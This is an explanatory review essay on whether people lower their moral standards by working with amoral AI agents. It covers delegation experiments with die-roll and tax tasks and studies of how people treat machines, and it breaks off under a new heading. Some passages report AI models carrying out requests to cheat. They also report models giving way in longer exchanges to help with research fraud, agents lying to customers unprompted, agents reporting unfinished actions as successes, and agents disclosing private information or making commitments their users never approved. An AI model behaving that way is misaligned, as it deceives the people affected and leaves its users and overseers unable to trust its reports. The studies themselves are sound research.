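# Do people lower their moral standards after prolonged interaction with amoral AI agents?

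## What would count as lowering one's moral standards, and how it is measured

Behavioural ethics, the branch of psychology and economics that studies how people act when they can gain from wrongdoing, has for most of its history looked at people on their own or influencing one another. More recently, researchers have also studied how people interact with machines, such as programs that play games against them for money, robots that they can insult, and AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An AI agent can lie for its user without showing guilt, or take the user's abuse without protesting. Whether prolonged interaction with such agents makes people more dishonest or more callous is an open question, partly because "lowering one's moral standards" can mean several things.

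In a hypothetical case, an employee of a firm that sells air purifiers has had an AI agent write the product pages for eight months. The pages say the filter catches "up to 99 percent" of dust, although it caught 90 percent in the firm's own test. The agent wrote this after she asked for stronger copy, and no customer complained.

She may have started using the agent for worse things. In the first month she asked it for stronger copy, and by the eighth she is asking it for a quotation from a customer who does not exist. How she treats machines counts as conduct too. She might swear at the agent when it is slow, or lie to a supplier's chatbot to get a refund.

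Her conduct toward people is a separate matter. She may now lie directly to a colleague about a sales figure. If her months with the agent caused that, it is carry-over, a change in how someone treats or judges people that comes from earlier dealings with a machine. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) uses the broader term "moral spillover" for any transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another.

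Her judgement may also have changed, so that she now calls a rival's invented test result marketing when a year ago she would have called it fraud. Or her judgement may be unchanged, but she has stopped paying attention to whether the page is honest. She would still say that the 99 percent is a lie if someone asked her directly, but nobody does, and she no longer asks herself. She checks only the spelling and the price before publishing the page.

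If a standard is the line a person draws between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, only the change in judgement is strictly a lower moral standard. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) argued in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that people can switch their self-reproach on and off, which allows "different types of conduct with the same moral standards". Several of the ways they described are available to the employee. "Stronger copy" is a euphemism, responsibility can seem to lie with the agent because it wrote the sentence, and the employee never sees the buyer with the dusty flat. In their study of 799 schoolchildren near Rome, a greater readiness to use such excuses went with less guilt and more aggression. This correlation in children supports the general mechanism but does not show whether a machine can trigger it.

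Theorists now also separate moral standards from conduct in models of AI. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) holds each person's moral preferences fixed within an interaction and lets the AI change only which actions are possible, yet behaviour still shifts. The distinction matters in practice because conduct that worsened when a tool made it easy may well recover once the tool is gone, while there is less reason to expect a changed standard to recover.

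### Amoral, immoral and obedient agents

An amoral agent is one that acts without bearing any moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest or unkind. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) says that people who could profit from cheating sometimes don't, in part because they want to avoid this cost, and notes that machines do not face it.

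An amoral agent can behave well in one task and badly in another. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) mentions simulations of an algorithm that cooperates about as well as people do in strategic games. The same algorithm lied as much as possible in a task where two players earn more by lying together.

An immoral agent, unlike an amoral one, feels moral discomfort and acts anyway, like a human copywriter who knows that the 99 percent figure is false and feels bad about it but writes it for the bonus. Obedience is a separate property, which concerns whose instructions an agent follows. A nervous trainee may obey an instruction and feel guilty about it. An AI model that its developer has trained to refuse false advertising will disobey an employee who requests it, but is still amoral in the sense used here because discomfort doesn't cause the refusal. The combination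 of amorality and obedience matters because, in the 2025 delegation experiments, machines mostly carried out instructions to cheat that human agents often refused.

Whether any AI system has feelings is disputed, but the employee's behaviour depends mainly on what she believes about the agent. In the Chinese-language review *人工智能应用对人类道德的影响及认知神经机制*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2025) report that people tend to see AI as moderately able to plan and act but hardly able to feel. They don't expect it to suffer from what they do or to think less of them for it.

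### The kind of partner and the partner's behaviour

Suppose the employee really has become less honest. This could be a partner-type effect, where people hold themselves to lower standards when working with a machine, however it behaves. It could also be a partner-conduct effect, where she became less honest because her copywriter, whether machine or human, kept supplying exaggerations without objection. A better-behaved agent would help only with the partner-conduct effect.

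To separate the effect of a partner's label from the effect of its behaviour, an experimenter has to vary both. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested both effects with 4,171 American adults. Each participant played ten rounds of a cooperation game with a partner described as either a bot or a person. The partner was always a program, which followed one of four strategies: cooperate every time, defect every time, choose at random, or copy the participant's last move ("tit for tat"). Every strategy appeared under both descriptions, so the two effects could be measured separately. Participants then played with a new partner who was human, and Harrell and Traeger found that both the first partner's label and its behaviour affected how participants treated the new one.

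Many other studies test only half of the question. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies that compared dealing with a machine and dealing with a person. It found that people behaved less generously and showed less moral concern toward machines. The review included a study only if the machine and the human performed alike. That is the right rule for isolating the effect of partner type, but it means the result doesn't show what a badly behaved machine does to people. A set of experiments that Harrell and Traeger discuss has the opposite gap. People whom an algorithm had treated unfairly were afterwards less willing to punish an unfair human. No group met a fair or neutral algorithm, so the change may have come from the unfairness or simply from contact with an algorithm.

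### Four roles a machine can play

The employee's agent is a delegate, one of four roles through which a machine can affect people's behaviour. This classification, the most widely used, comes from the 2021 review by Köbis and colleagues. As a role model, a machine shows behaviour that people may take for normal, as when human traders copy the manipulative tactics of trading algorithms. As an advisor, it recommends a course of action. As a partner, it joins in wrongdoing from which both sides gain. As a delegate, it carries out the act for the principal, the person who gives the instructions and stays at a distance.

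They call role models and advisors "influencers" because they affect what a person thinks is right. They call partners and delegates "enablers" because they let a person act on selfish wishes she already had while still believing that her standards are intact. An influencer's effect should therefore show up in a person's judgements, and an enabler's should show up first in her conduct and attention. In the air-purifier case, this scheme predicts that the person's behaviour will slip well before her opinions do.

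The 2021 paper treated enablers as the greater worry. The evidence on whether adults conform to machines as they do to people was mixed but mostly negative, and it covered only non-moral matters. Children seemed more open to influence. The evidence on advice came from one large experiment, in which encouragement to cheat worked as well from an AI as from a human. The paper describes its own discussion of partners as largely speculative. All of this predates the mass use of chatbots that can argue a case at length, so the paper's ranking of the roles holds up less well today than the roles themselves. The paper also warns that the roles overlap, and in practice they do. For example, an agent that writes "up to 99 percent" unprompted is a delegate, but it also sets an example, which makes it something of a role model.

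### The measuring tools

The standard test of dishonesty is the die-roll task, which the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid according to the report. Researchers can't tell whether a single report is true, but they can detect lying across a group. Honest reports average 3.5, so if a thousand reports average 4, some participants lied, and the group gained a fifth of what it could have gained by lying (0.5 out of a possible 2.5). *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 papers with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries and found that people lie surprisingly little. Its new experiments suggested that this is mainly because people want to be honest and want to be seen as honest.

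The version in the 2025 experiments of Köbis and colleagues makes the trade-off easy to calculate. A reported 1 pays 1 cent, a 2 pays 2 cents, and so on up to 6, over ten rolls. An honest roll is worth

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5 cents,

so ten honest rolls earn 35 cents on average. Ten reported sixes earn 60. Full cheating therefore brings in 25 cents more, and a person who weighs only these two options cheats when 25 cents outweighs the moral cost of doing so.

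Someone can also cheat partially, by adding one to every roll below six. She then earns about 43 cents on average, 8 more than by reporting honestly. Suppose reporting all sixes would feel as bad to her as losing 22 cents, and adding one as bad as losing 3. She would then be 3 cents better off reporting all sixes and 5 cents better off adding one, so she adds one. A seller who would never invent a product but is comfortable exaggerating with the words "up to" is in roughly the same position.

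The same arithmetic shows that people can cheat more without lowering their moral standards. Suppose a man's moral cost for full cheating is 30 cents, and he stays honest because he would gain less than that. If a machine then does the reporting, so that he never has to state the lie, his cost might fall to 20 cents. He would now cheat, though his opinion of cheating may not have changed. A rise in cheating on the task therefore shows that the balance of gain and cost has shifted, but a different instrument is needed to find out whether the standard has shifted too.

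Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which behaviour in the task predicted fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive sales practices, even though the stakes are only 25 cents. Privacy is a more serious limitation for the present question. *How often do you cheat?* points out that a test which reveals dishonesty only in the aggregate cannot tie it to particular people, and a study that follows the same individuals for months needs to do this. Researchers can see the true number if they show the roll on a screen, as the 2025 experiments did, but participants then report somewhat more honestly. Another option is the matrix task, in which participants say how many puzzles they solved and the researcher compares this with their actual performance. It is one of the four tasks that Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) reviewed across 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies*.

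Researchers test selfishness with games such as the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 dollars and the other gets nothing. A player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

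Choices in both games reflect more than morals. A participant who gives a machine nothing in the dictator game may reasonably think that a machine has no use for money. A player in the prisoner's dilemma may defect out of greed or out of fear that the other player will defect. Köbis and colleagues remark that games of this sort mostly lack a clear ethical component. The games are more informative about morals when the other player is a human stranger, because a drop in generosity then leaves a person worse off.

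Ratings of wrongdoing are the most direct measure of a moral standard. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), participants read short scenes, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. They rated each scene from 1 to 9 for how immoral it was and how much punishment it deserved. After participants talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for leniency, their average immorality rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.1, and it was 7.0 two weeks later. The punishment ratings did not change significantly. With only 53 participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results suggest that people can judge an act less wrong without judging it less deserving of punishment. Ratings also take little effort to give, and people may not act on them. Manoli and Pauketat describe a gap between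 intention and action, well documented in research on environmental behaviour, in which people form a good intention but do not follow it through.

No test of attention is as well established as these. In one workable test, the experimenter would ask people to proofread a page containing both spelling mistakes and false claims, without mentioning honesty, and count how many of the false claims they raise. The experimenter would then ask about each claim directly. Someone who condemns a claim only when asked about it has kept the standard but stopped applying it unprompted.

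### A study that would answer the question

The decisive experiment would recruit several hundred people who write product descriptions for pay, test them all at the start, and randomly assign them to four groups for perhaps eight weeks. One group would work with an agent that writes any claim they request, and another with an agent that refuses to write false claims. Both agents are amoral by the definition above, though they behave differently. The third group would work with a human writer, and the fourth would write alone. Everyone would then take the tests with people, without AI: die rolls that researchers can trace to individuals, splitting money with a stranger, ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a new human partner, rating other sellers' false claims, and the proofreading page. They would repeat the tests a month later.

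The pattern of results would show which change had happened. If the first group cheated freely through its agent but matched the others on every later test, the effect was limited to what people did through the agent. Lower ratings of wrongdoing would mean a lower standard. Steady ratings with more missed claims on the proofreading page would mean that people had become less attentive. Comparing the two agents gives the partner-conduct effect. Comparing the well-behaved agent with the human gives the partner-type effect, provided that the human declines the same requests in similar words. It would be hard to hire a human match for the first agent, because that person would have to write any falsehood for two months without objecting. Harrell and Traeger avoided that problem by presenting a program as a person, but here participants would have to keep believing this through weeks of daily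 messages.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment that tested 124 people's judgements of moral dilemmas at baseline, a week later, and again two weeks after that. Some participants discussed dilemmas with a chatbot, but only in the second wave. *One size fits all?* repeatedly tested how considerately people treated a social robot over three days with it, but had no equivalent test of how they treated humans. *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, compared robot and human advisors after prolonged collaboration and found that people often drifted back toward their first preferences when they heard different advice. Harrell and Traeger used random assignment and a new human partner, but the exposure was ten rounds of a game.

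The main gap is in long-term evidence. Guo and colleagues observe that research has concentrated on immediate judgement and behaviour, and they call for longitudinal studies. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, find almost no systematic work on how repeated reliance on language models affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves. Expense and ethics are likely reasons. If researchers want to give people an AI agent that lies on request for eight weeks, and suspect that it will make them worse, they have to persuade a review board that the participants will recover.

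## Cheating by instructing a machine

An eight-week trial may be hard to get past a review board, but short experiments are not, and they already show what people ask a machine to do when they can profit by lying. The fullest set is the 13 experiments in a 2025 paper by Köbis and colleagues, which opens with cases from business. In one, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Rytr, whose AI tool turned a user's vague guidance into reviews containing specific, false claims. Users of such a tool never have to type the lie, like the employee who asks for "stronger copy" and receives "up to 99 percent".

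Dishonest delegation requires a principal to ask for the cheating, openly or otherwise, and an agent to do it. Using a machine as the agent could make either step easier, and the experiments measured the two steps separately.

### Rules, training data and a dial

In Study 1, 597 Americans played the die-roll task, in which reporting a higher roll earns more money. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen. The researchers randomly assigned some people to report the rolls themselves and the rest to have a simple program report for them. This second group instructed the program in one of three ways.

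With explicit rules, the principal entered the number the program should report for each of the six faces. To cheat, she had to enter a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6".

When the participant instructed the program through training data, she picked one of three sets of examples. The reports matched the rolls in one set, sometimes exceeded them in another, and were always six in the last. Each set listed ten rolls but only five reports, partly to imitate programmers, who rarely read all of their data. The choice was still informed, because when the researchers showed the sets to a separate group, the most common prediction about each was correct.

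To instruct the program by goal, the principal set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Each position gave the program a target total between 35, the true sum of the rolls, and 60. The program then altered rolls at random until it reached the target. A principal who turned the dial to "maximize profit" therefore collected the maximum of 60 cents without mentioning a number.

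Study 2 had 801 participants and used the same interfaces, but people in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves. Its figures for the three interfaces cover only those who chose the machine.

| Method of reporting | Honest in Study 1 (95% interval) | Honest in Study 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Explicit rules | about 75% (67–81) | about 75% (67–84) |
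| Training data | about 50% (43–60) | about 50% (37–58) |
| Goal dial | about 15% (8–19) | about 15% (10–25) |

People evidently cheated about as much when they chose to delegate as when they had to. The researchers had expected more people to choose the machine when its interface was vague, but about half delegated regardless of the interface. People seem to have used the vagueness of a dial as cover for cheating, but they don't seem to have delegated in order to get that cover.

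The dial's seven positions probably affected the exact honesty rate of 15 percent, but they don't explain the direction of the effect. Only one position counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have looked honest about 14 percent of the time. But random turning would also have put only a sixth of the cheaters at full profit. Between a third and a half of them went that far, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, a summary from the institution where several of the researchers work. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the average reported roll instead of counting honest people, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

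Nobody predicted the result for explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues expected writing a dishonest rule to feel about as bad as lying in person, since the principal has to spell out the lie. But honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent. Perhaps lying feels different when a program files the false number. Or perhaps honesty fell because people wrote one set of rules instead of choosing ten separate times whether to tell the truth, which would have nothing to do with machines. No group wrote rules for reports it would later make itself, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

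### Requests in plain language

People now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague. This allows a fair comparison between human and machine agents, because people can give both instructions in the same form.

In Study 3, 390 principals did the die-roll task in three ways, in random order. They reported rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a chatbot, and wrote instructions for a human agent. Afterwards they stated what they had wanted each agent to report, and by these accounts about 25 percent of the instructions were requests to cheat. GPT-4 classified 26 percent of the instructions as requests to cheat. Human raters classified 40 percent that way, mainly because they saw partial cheating in many instructions whose writers did not admit to any.

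On this task, any difference between how much cheating principals asked of machines and how much they asked of people was too small to distinguish from chance.

The overall level of cheating is also surprising. Köbis and colleagues had listed natural language among the interfaces that allow vague orders, yet people cheated through it about as often as through explicit rules and far less than through the dial. An empty text box may encourage cheating less than a dial that displays "maximize profit" as a normal setting, because people have to come up with the idea themselves and put it into words.

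Study 4 used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their earnings, on which they owed a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar kept 65 cents if she declared all of it and the whole dollar if she declared nothing. Unlike misreporting a die roll, underreporting earnings took money from a charity that most participants said they supported.

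Here the kind of agent did matter slightly. Principals intended machine agents to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents 85.0 percent. The gap was statistically reliable, but it was worth less than one cent per dollar earned, and neither human raters nor GPT-4 could detect it in the wording of the instructions. Köbis and colleagues reply that two percentage points would be a lot of money for a tax authority. Before running the analysis, they removed 41 of the 993 recruits as likely bots and another 257, most of whom had misunderstood the task, for unusable instructions.

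### Who carries out the request

The gap between people and machines was much wider at the second step. For Study 3, the researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and offered them up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal had wanted, so agents who refused to cheat gave up money. When the instruction was honest, people and GPT-4 both followed it more than 96 percent of the time. When the principal asked for full cheating (one wrote "please cheat for the maximum"), human agents complied in 42 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Society. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent.

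Principals might have given machines blunter instructions, so the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, without saying which were which. The machines still complied, while many of the human agents still refused.

"Refused" is slightly too strong a word for what people did in the tax game, though. According to the accepted manuscript of Köbis and colleagues, when a principal wanted no income declared, human agents declared all of it in 35 percent of cases, part of it in 39 percent, and none in 26 percent. Machine agents declared all of it in 35 percent of cases, part of it in 4 percent, and none in 61 percent. People and machines were fully honest equally often, but when they were dishonest, people tended to declare part of the income, while machines nearly always declared none.

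At the study's proportions, about 104 of every 1,000 instructions in the tax game would be requests to declare nothing. Human agents would carry out about 27 of these in full and machines about 64, but either kind of agent would cheat to some extent on about 68. Using human agents instead of machines reduced how much income went undeclared but hardly changed how often cheating happened.

Köbis and colleagues also worry that cheating will become more frequent. Even if people ask machines for nothing worse than they ask of each other, they may delegate more often because a machine is available at any hour. As a counterpoint, Köbis and colleagues mention that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a conversation with a colleague.

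### Guardrails and newer models

The researchers then tried to make the models refuse. They gave GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 the principals' requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. Without any warning, Llama complied with 79 percent of the requests and each of the others with 98 percent. The researchers wrote three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is a form of dishonesty, and, strictest of all, a ban on misreporting rolls under any circumstances. They placed each warning either at the end of the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which users don't see.

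GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest under every warning. The newer models still cheated in most cases unless the user's message ended with the strict prohibition. The models were somewhat more cautious in the tax game, where any warning at the end of the message made most responses honest for every model except Llama, but the strict prohibition again worked best. The prohibition is an odd safeguard to depend on, because a user who wants to cheat would have to add it herself, and a company that added it for her would have to foresee the particular lie.

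All four models are now well out of date. More recent tests, which used different requests, suggest that compliance depends heavily on who built the model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things like radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

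Academic fraud is closer to the cheating in the die-roll task. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test by Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg in which 13 models received requests ranging from naive questions to outright fraud, such as writing a machine learning paper with invented results. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. When the simulated user continued the conversation, even with simple replies like "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with some of the requests. The Claude models were the most resistant. In a separate, stricter test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 produced material usable for fraud about 1 percent of the time, compared with more than 30 percent for Grok-3.

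The models gave way in longer exchanges, which matters for anyone who works with an agent over months. A principal in the die-roll experiments wrote one instruction and got no reply, but a real user can rephrase, insist or start again. A refusal rate from single requests is therefore weak evidence of how such an exchange ends.

Other tests concern lies that no user requested. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had 18 models serve a company that would rather deny a customer something it owes. The test first used a neutral question to confirm that the model knew about the entitlement, so ignorance could not explain a later denial. The rate of lying varied widely between model families, and further training aimed at honesty reduced it. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents working under pressure, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and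 counted between zero and about 25 percent of cases as deception, depending on the model. Higher rates may partly reflect a readiness to report an unfinished action as a success.

In *Trilemma* (2026), agents represented different users in a shared task and had to communicate in a channel the others could read. Agents built on each of the nine models deceived others, disclosed private information, or made commitments their user had not approved. Their explanations sounded professional and the outcome usually suited the user, so the user had little reason to check how the agent had reached it.

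None of these tests repeats the die-roll or tax games, so the compliance rates of 60 to 95 percent may not hold for current models. Better refusals would help with explicit requests to cheat, but not much with an agent that lies on its own initiative, because there is no request to refuse. The principal can then profit from a lie that she neither ordered nor noticed, though her own conduct has not become worse in any ordinary sense. The employee with the air-purifier pages is close to this situation.

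The results about principals in Studies 1 and 2 are less likely to go out of date because they describe how people use rules, examples and dials. The programs in those studies were simple and worked exactly as described in the interface.

### Deniability and blame

Köbis and colleagues attribute the ranking of the interfaces to plausible deniability. A person who turns a dial toward profit can tell herself that she didn't choose how the program would make it, and this makes the result feel less wrong. The idea draws on Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), who called it "moral wiggle room". In one of their experiments, people dividing money could find out for free whether the option that paid them more would hurt the other person. Many preferred not to find out and took the larger payment, although most people chose fairly when they could not avoid seeing the consequences.

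People can shift blame without such ignorance. A manager can know exactly what her subordinate will do and still expect others to blame him. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this in a game where people could punish an unfair division. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports in its review of earlier work that more people delegated when punishment was possible, because the agent was then punished instead. Fair outcomes were still about as common as without delegation because agents who expected to be punished chose more fairly, but a machine doesn't have this reason to be fair.

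The same review covers two experiments on sharing money. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that principals picked the agents who would give the least to others, and that donations fell. Gawn and Innes found that merely having the option to delegate made people less generous, including those who would have been generous if they had decided directly.

Deniability accounts well for the difference in cheating between the rules and the dial. It accounts less well for the difference between reporting for oneself and writing rules, since someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't plausibly deny intending to cheat. Blame shifting could explain that second difference if people can blame a machine, and it seems that they can. Fernández Domingos and colleagues put people into mixed groups with artificial agents to work toward a shared target. Of 15 people whose groups had failed, 12 believed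 that the humans had contributed more, when in fact the agents had contributed very slightly more.

Direct evidence for either explanation is limited. After the tasks, Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and related feelings, but could not clearly interpret the answers. The case for lower moral discomfort therefore rests on the pattern of choices. It would be stronger if people who used the dial had also reported less guilt than people who cheated by rule.

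*Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025) offers some support from a related problem. In this laboratory experiment, participants reported a random draw to a human or machine auditor that might detect a lie and impose a penalty. When they knew the rules for checking, they cheated about as much with either. When the rules were obscure, they overstated more to the machine, and they divided more sharply into people who told the truth and people who claimed the maximum. The obscurity concerned the chance of getting caught, so the result is only an analogy to the dial. Still, in both cases, people dealing with a machine were less honest when they could not see, or did not have to specify, exactly what it would do.

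A principal can also influence an outcome by choosing whom to hire, without giving any instruction. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals selected an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. This matches what Hamman and colleagues found among humans. In a market for AI agents, customers who can compare track records may therefore reward the agents that cheat, even if no customer asks them to.

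### When delegation made people more cooperative

Some experiments suggest the opposite. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, found that people who programmed a machine to act for them in a social dilemma cooperated more than people who acted directly. They attributed this to the need to think ahead when writing a program.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found something similar in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses everything. The fair solution is for each player to give 2 units every round, which brings the pot to 120 (6 × 2 × 10) and leaves each player with 20.

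When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player instead chose one of five ready-made agents beforehand and then only watched, 13 of 15 groups did. The agents were named with neutral letters so that labels like "fair" wouldn't influence the choice. In another version, players set their own agent's first contribution and how it would react to the others, and 7 of 8 groups succeeded. Mixed groups of three people and three agents did no better than people alone, and 11 of 16 succeeded.

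With numbers this small, the difference between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 could easily be chance. The players' choices of agent are more persuasive evidence. When players designed their own, only 8 percent made one that never contributed, while most made one that either contributed a steady 2 units or compensated when the others gave too little.

The researchers think delegating to an agent committed people to a plan. People who played for themselves often started with a fair contribution and then waited to see what the others would do. They could lose their nerve in round five or retaliate against someone who had stopped contributing, while an agent with a fixed plan does neither.

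If that is right, the machine may be incidental. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another experiment, in which de Melo and colleagues found that people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines. The result was the same when participants wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation, without a machine, so deciding beforehand was apparently enough to make them fairer.

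Deciding beforehand cannot explain the whole contrast with the die-roll task, though, because principals there also decided beforehand. The two tasks differ more in their payoffs. Suppose the other five players give their fair share, 100 units in all. A purely selfish sixth player who gives 20 keeps 20 for certain. If she gives nothing, she has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average, so she does better by contributing. In the die-roll task, each false six brings in extra money without risk. A delegate that helps someone stick to a financially sensible plan will therefore make her look public-spirited in the contribution game and dishonest in the die-roll task.

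The presence of other players also matters. In the group game, people may hold back because they fear that others will exploit them, and deciding in advance removes the moment when that fear takes over. Nobody can exploit them in a die-roll task, so delegation has no such fear to remove.

The interfaces also differed from the dial. Players in the group game picked or built an agent whose contributions followed definite rules, so they could not easily pretend they had wanted something else. It would be informative to give the same players a dial running from "help the group" to "keep my money" and see whether they still cooperated, which these experiments didn't do.

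Programming a delegate also doesn't reliably make people act fairly when fairness conflicts with self-interest. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several negotiation experiments in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people tend to be in person. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, a follow-up on the group game by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, examines what gets lost when people turn their intentions into a program. According to a summary by the Brussels university VUB, delegates can amplify social intentions but don't guarantee that the group succeeds.

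People in both lines of research were reluctant to delegate again. After trying all three methods, 74 percent of the principals in Studies 3 and 4 of Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of the cheaters shared it. Most players in the group game also wanted to play in person, even though the groups with delegates had done better. Köbis and colleagues conclude that keeping self-reporting available, or making it the default, could prevent some of the cheating. That sounds reasonable for a short and slightly dull task, but it is less clear that anyone would turn down help with a long one, such as writing forty product pages.

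### What people expect of an AI acting for them

One possible explanation for dishonest delegation is that people find stingy or dishonest acts more acceptable when an AI performs them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested a version of this explanation using money-sharing games with 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States.

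In their first experiment, 1,153 Britons rated every whole-pound split of £10 in the dictator game, where the receiver has no say. Half judged splits made by a human, and the rest judged the same splits made by a large language model to which a human had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings reflect what they thought other people would approve of, which is how the researchers define a social norm.

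Both groups shared the same norm and rated an even split as the most appropriate. But people rated 8 of the 11 splits, including the even one, lower when they came from the model. The biggest gap was for giving away £4, at about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. People marked the model down more for selfish splits than for generous ones.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject an offer when doing so left both sides with nothing. They considered rejection just as appropriate from a model acting on someone's behalf as from a person. They were also more tolerant of people who rejected a model's offer, although, oddly, this was clear only when the offer was generous.

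Participants rated selfish splits slightly lower when a person delegated them to an AI than when the person made them directly, so delegation did not make selfishness more acceptable. The experiment covered sharing, not lying, and participants judged other people's delegates, which is easier than judging one's own. Within those limits, the result counts against the idea that people cheat through machines because they think different rules apply.

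### What one session can show

A change in moral standards is unlikely to explain the differences between interfaces in Study 1. Participants were randomly assigned, so the group with the dial and the group that reported for itself must have started with roughly the same views on cheating. A few minutes later, the self-reporting group was 95 percent honest and the dial group about 15 percent. People do not usually revise their ethics that quickly. It is much more plausible that the dial let people cheat with less guilt.

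The experiments cannot fully settle the point, because they did not measure moral standards. At the end of Study 1, participants answered questions about how guilty they felt and how dishonest they thought their own behaviour had been. None of the reported questions were about how wrong cheating is, or what participants would think of someone else who cheated.

Making wrongdoing easier could still affect moral standards in the long run, even if no individual changes their mind. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* models how the mix of moral preferences in a population can shift over time because the AI agents that people choose to act for them change which kinds of people do well. This result is theoretical, and the delegation experiments could not have detected such a shift because they lasted only a single session.

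Study 4 includes one very short-term test of whether delegation affects what people do afterwards. Every participant declared income in three ways, in random order: in person, through a human and through a machine. If instructing a machine had made people more willing to cheat in person, those who did it first should have declared less when they later reported for themselves. The researchers found no effect of order. This is mildly reassuring about the first few minutes after delegating, but it doesn't show what happens after months of daily use.

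## Lying to machines and taking advantage of them

In many everyday dealings, people face a machine rather than delegate to one. A customer falsely tells a shop's chatbot that a parcel never arrived, or a driver cuts in front of a self-driving car because it is sure to brake. These people act for themselves, so they can't blame a delegate, but they may still feel less guilty than they would toward a shop assistant or another driver.

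On average, people treat machines worse in such dealings. Zhou and colleagues pooled 468 comparisons from 146 of the studies in their review. They expressed each difference in standard deviations (a measure called Hedges' g), counting 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative number means a lower score with machines.

| Response | Difference (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
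| Prosocial behaviour | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.376 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic play in economic games | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Stated trust | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust in behaviour | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Task performance | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |

Prosocial behaviour includes sharing money in a dictator game. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person facing a machine is less prosocial than about 74 percent of people facing a human. For moral engagement, which covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt, the figure is about 65 percent. Trust and task performance barely differ. People seem to rely on a machine about as readily as on a person but feel they owe it less.

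The averages come from only nine and eight studies, though the results agreed closely. Most of the research in the review covers single encounters, and none of it used generative AI. The averages also don't show why people hold back with machines. Finding that out takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Reporting to a person or to a machine

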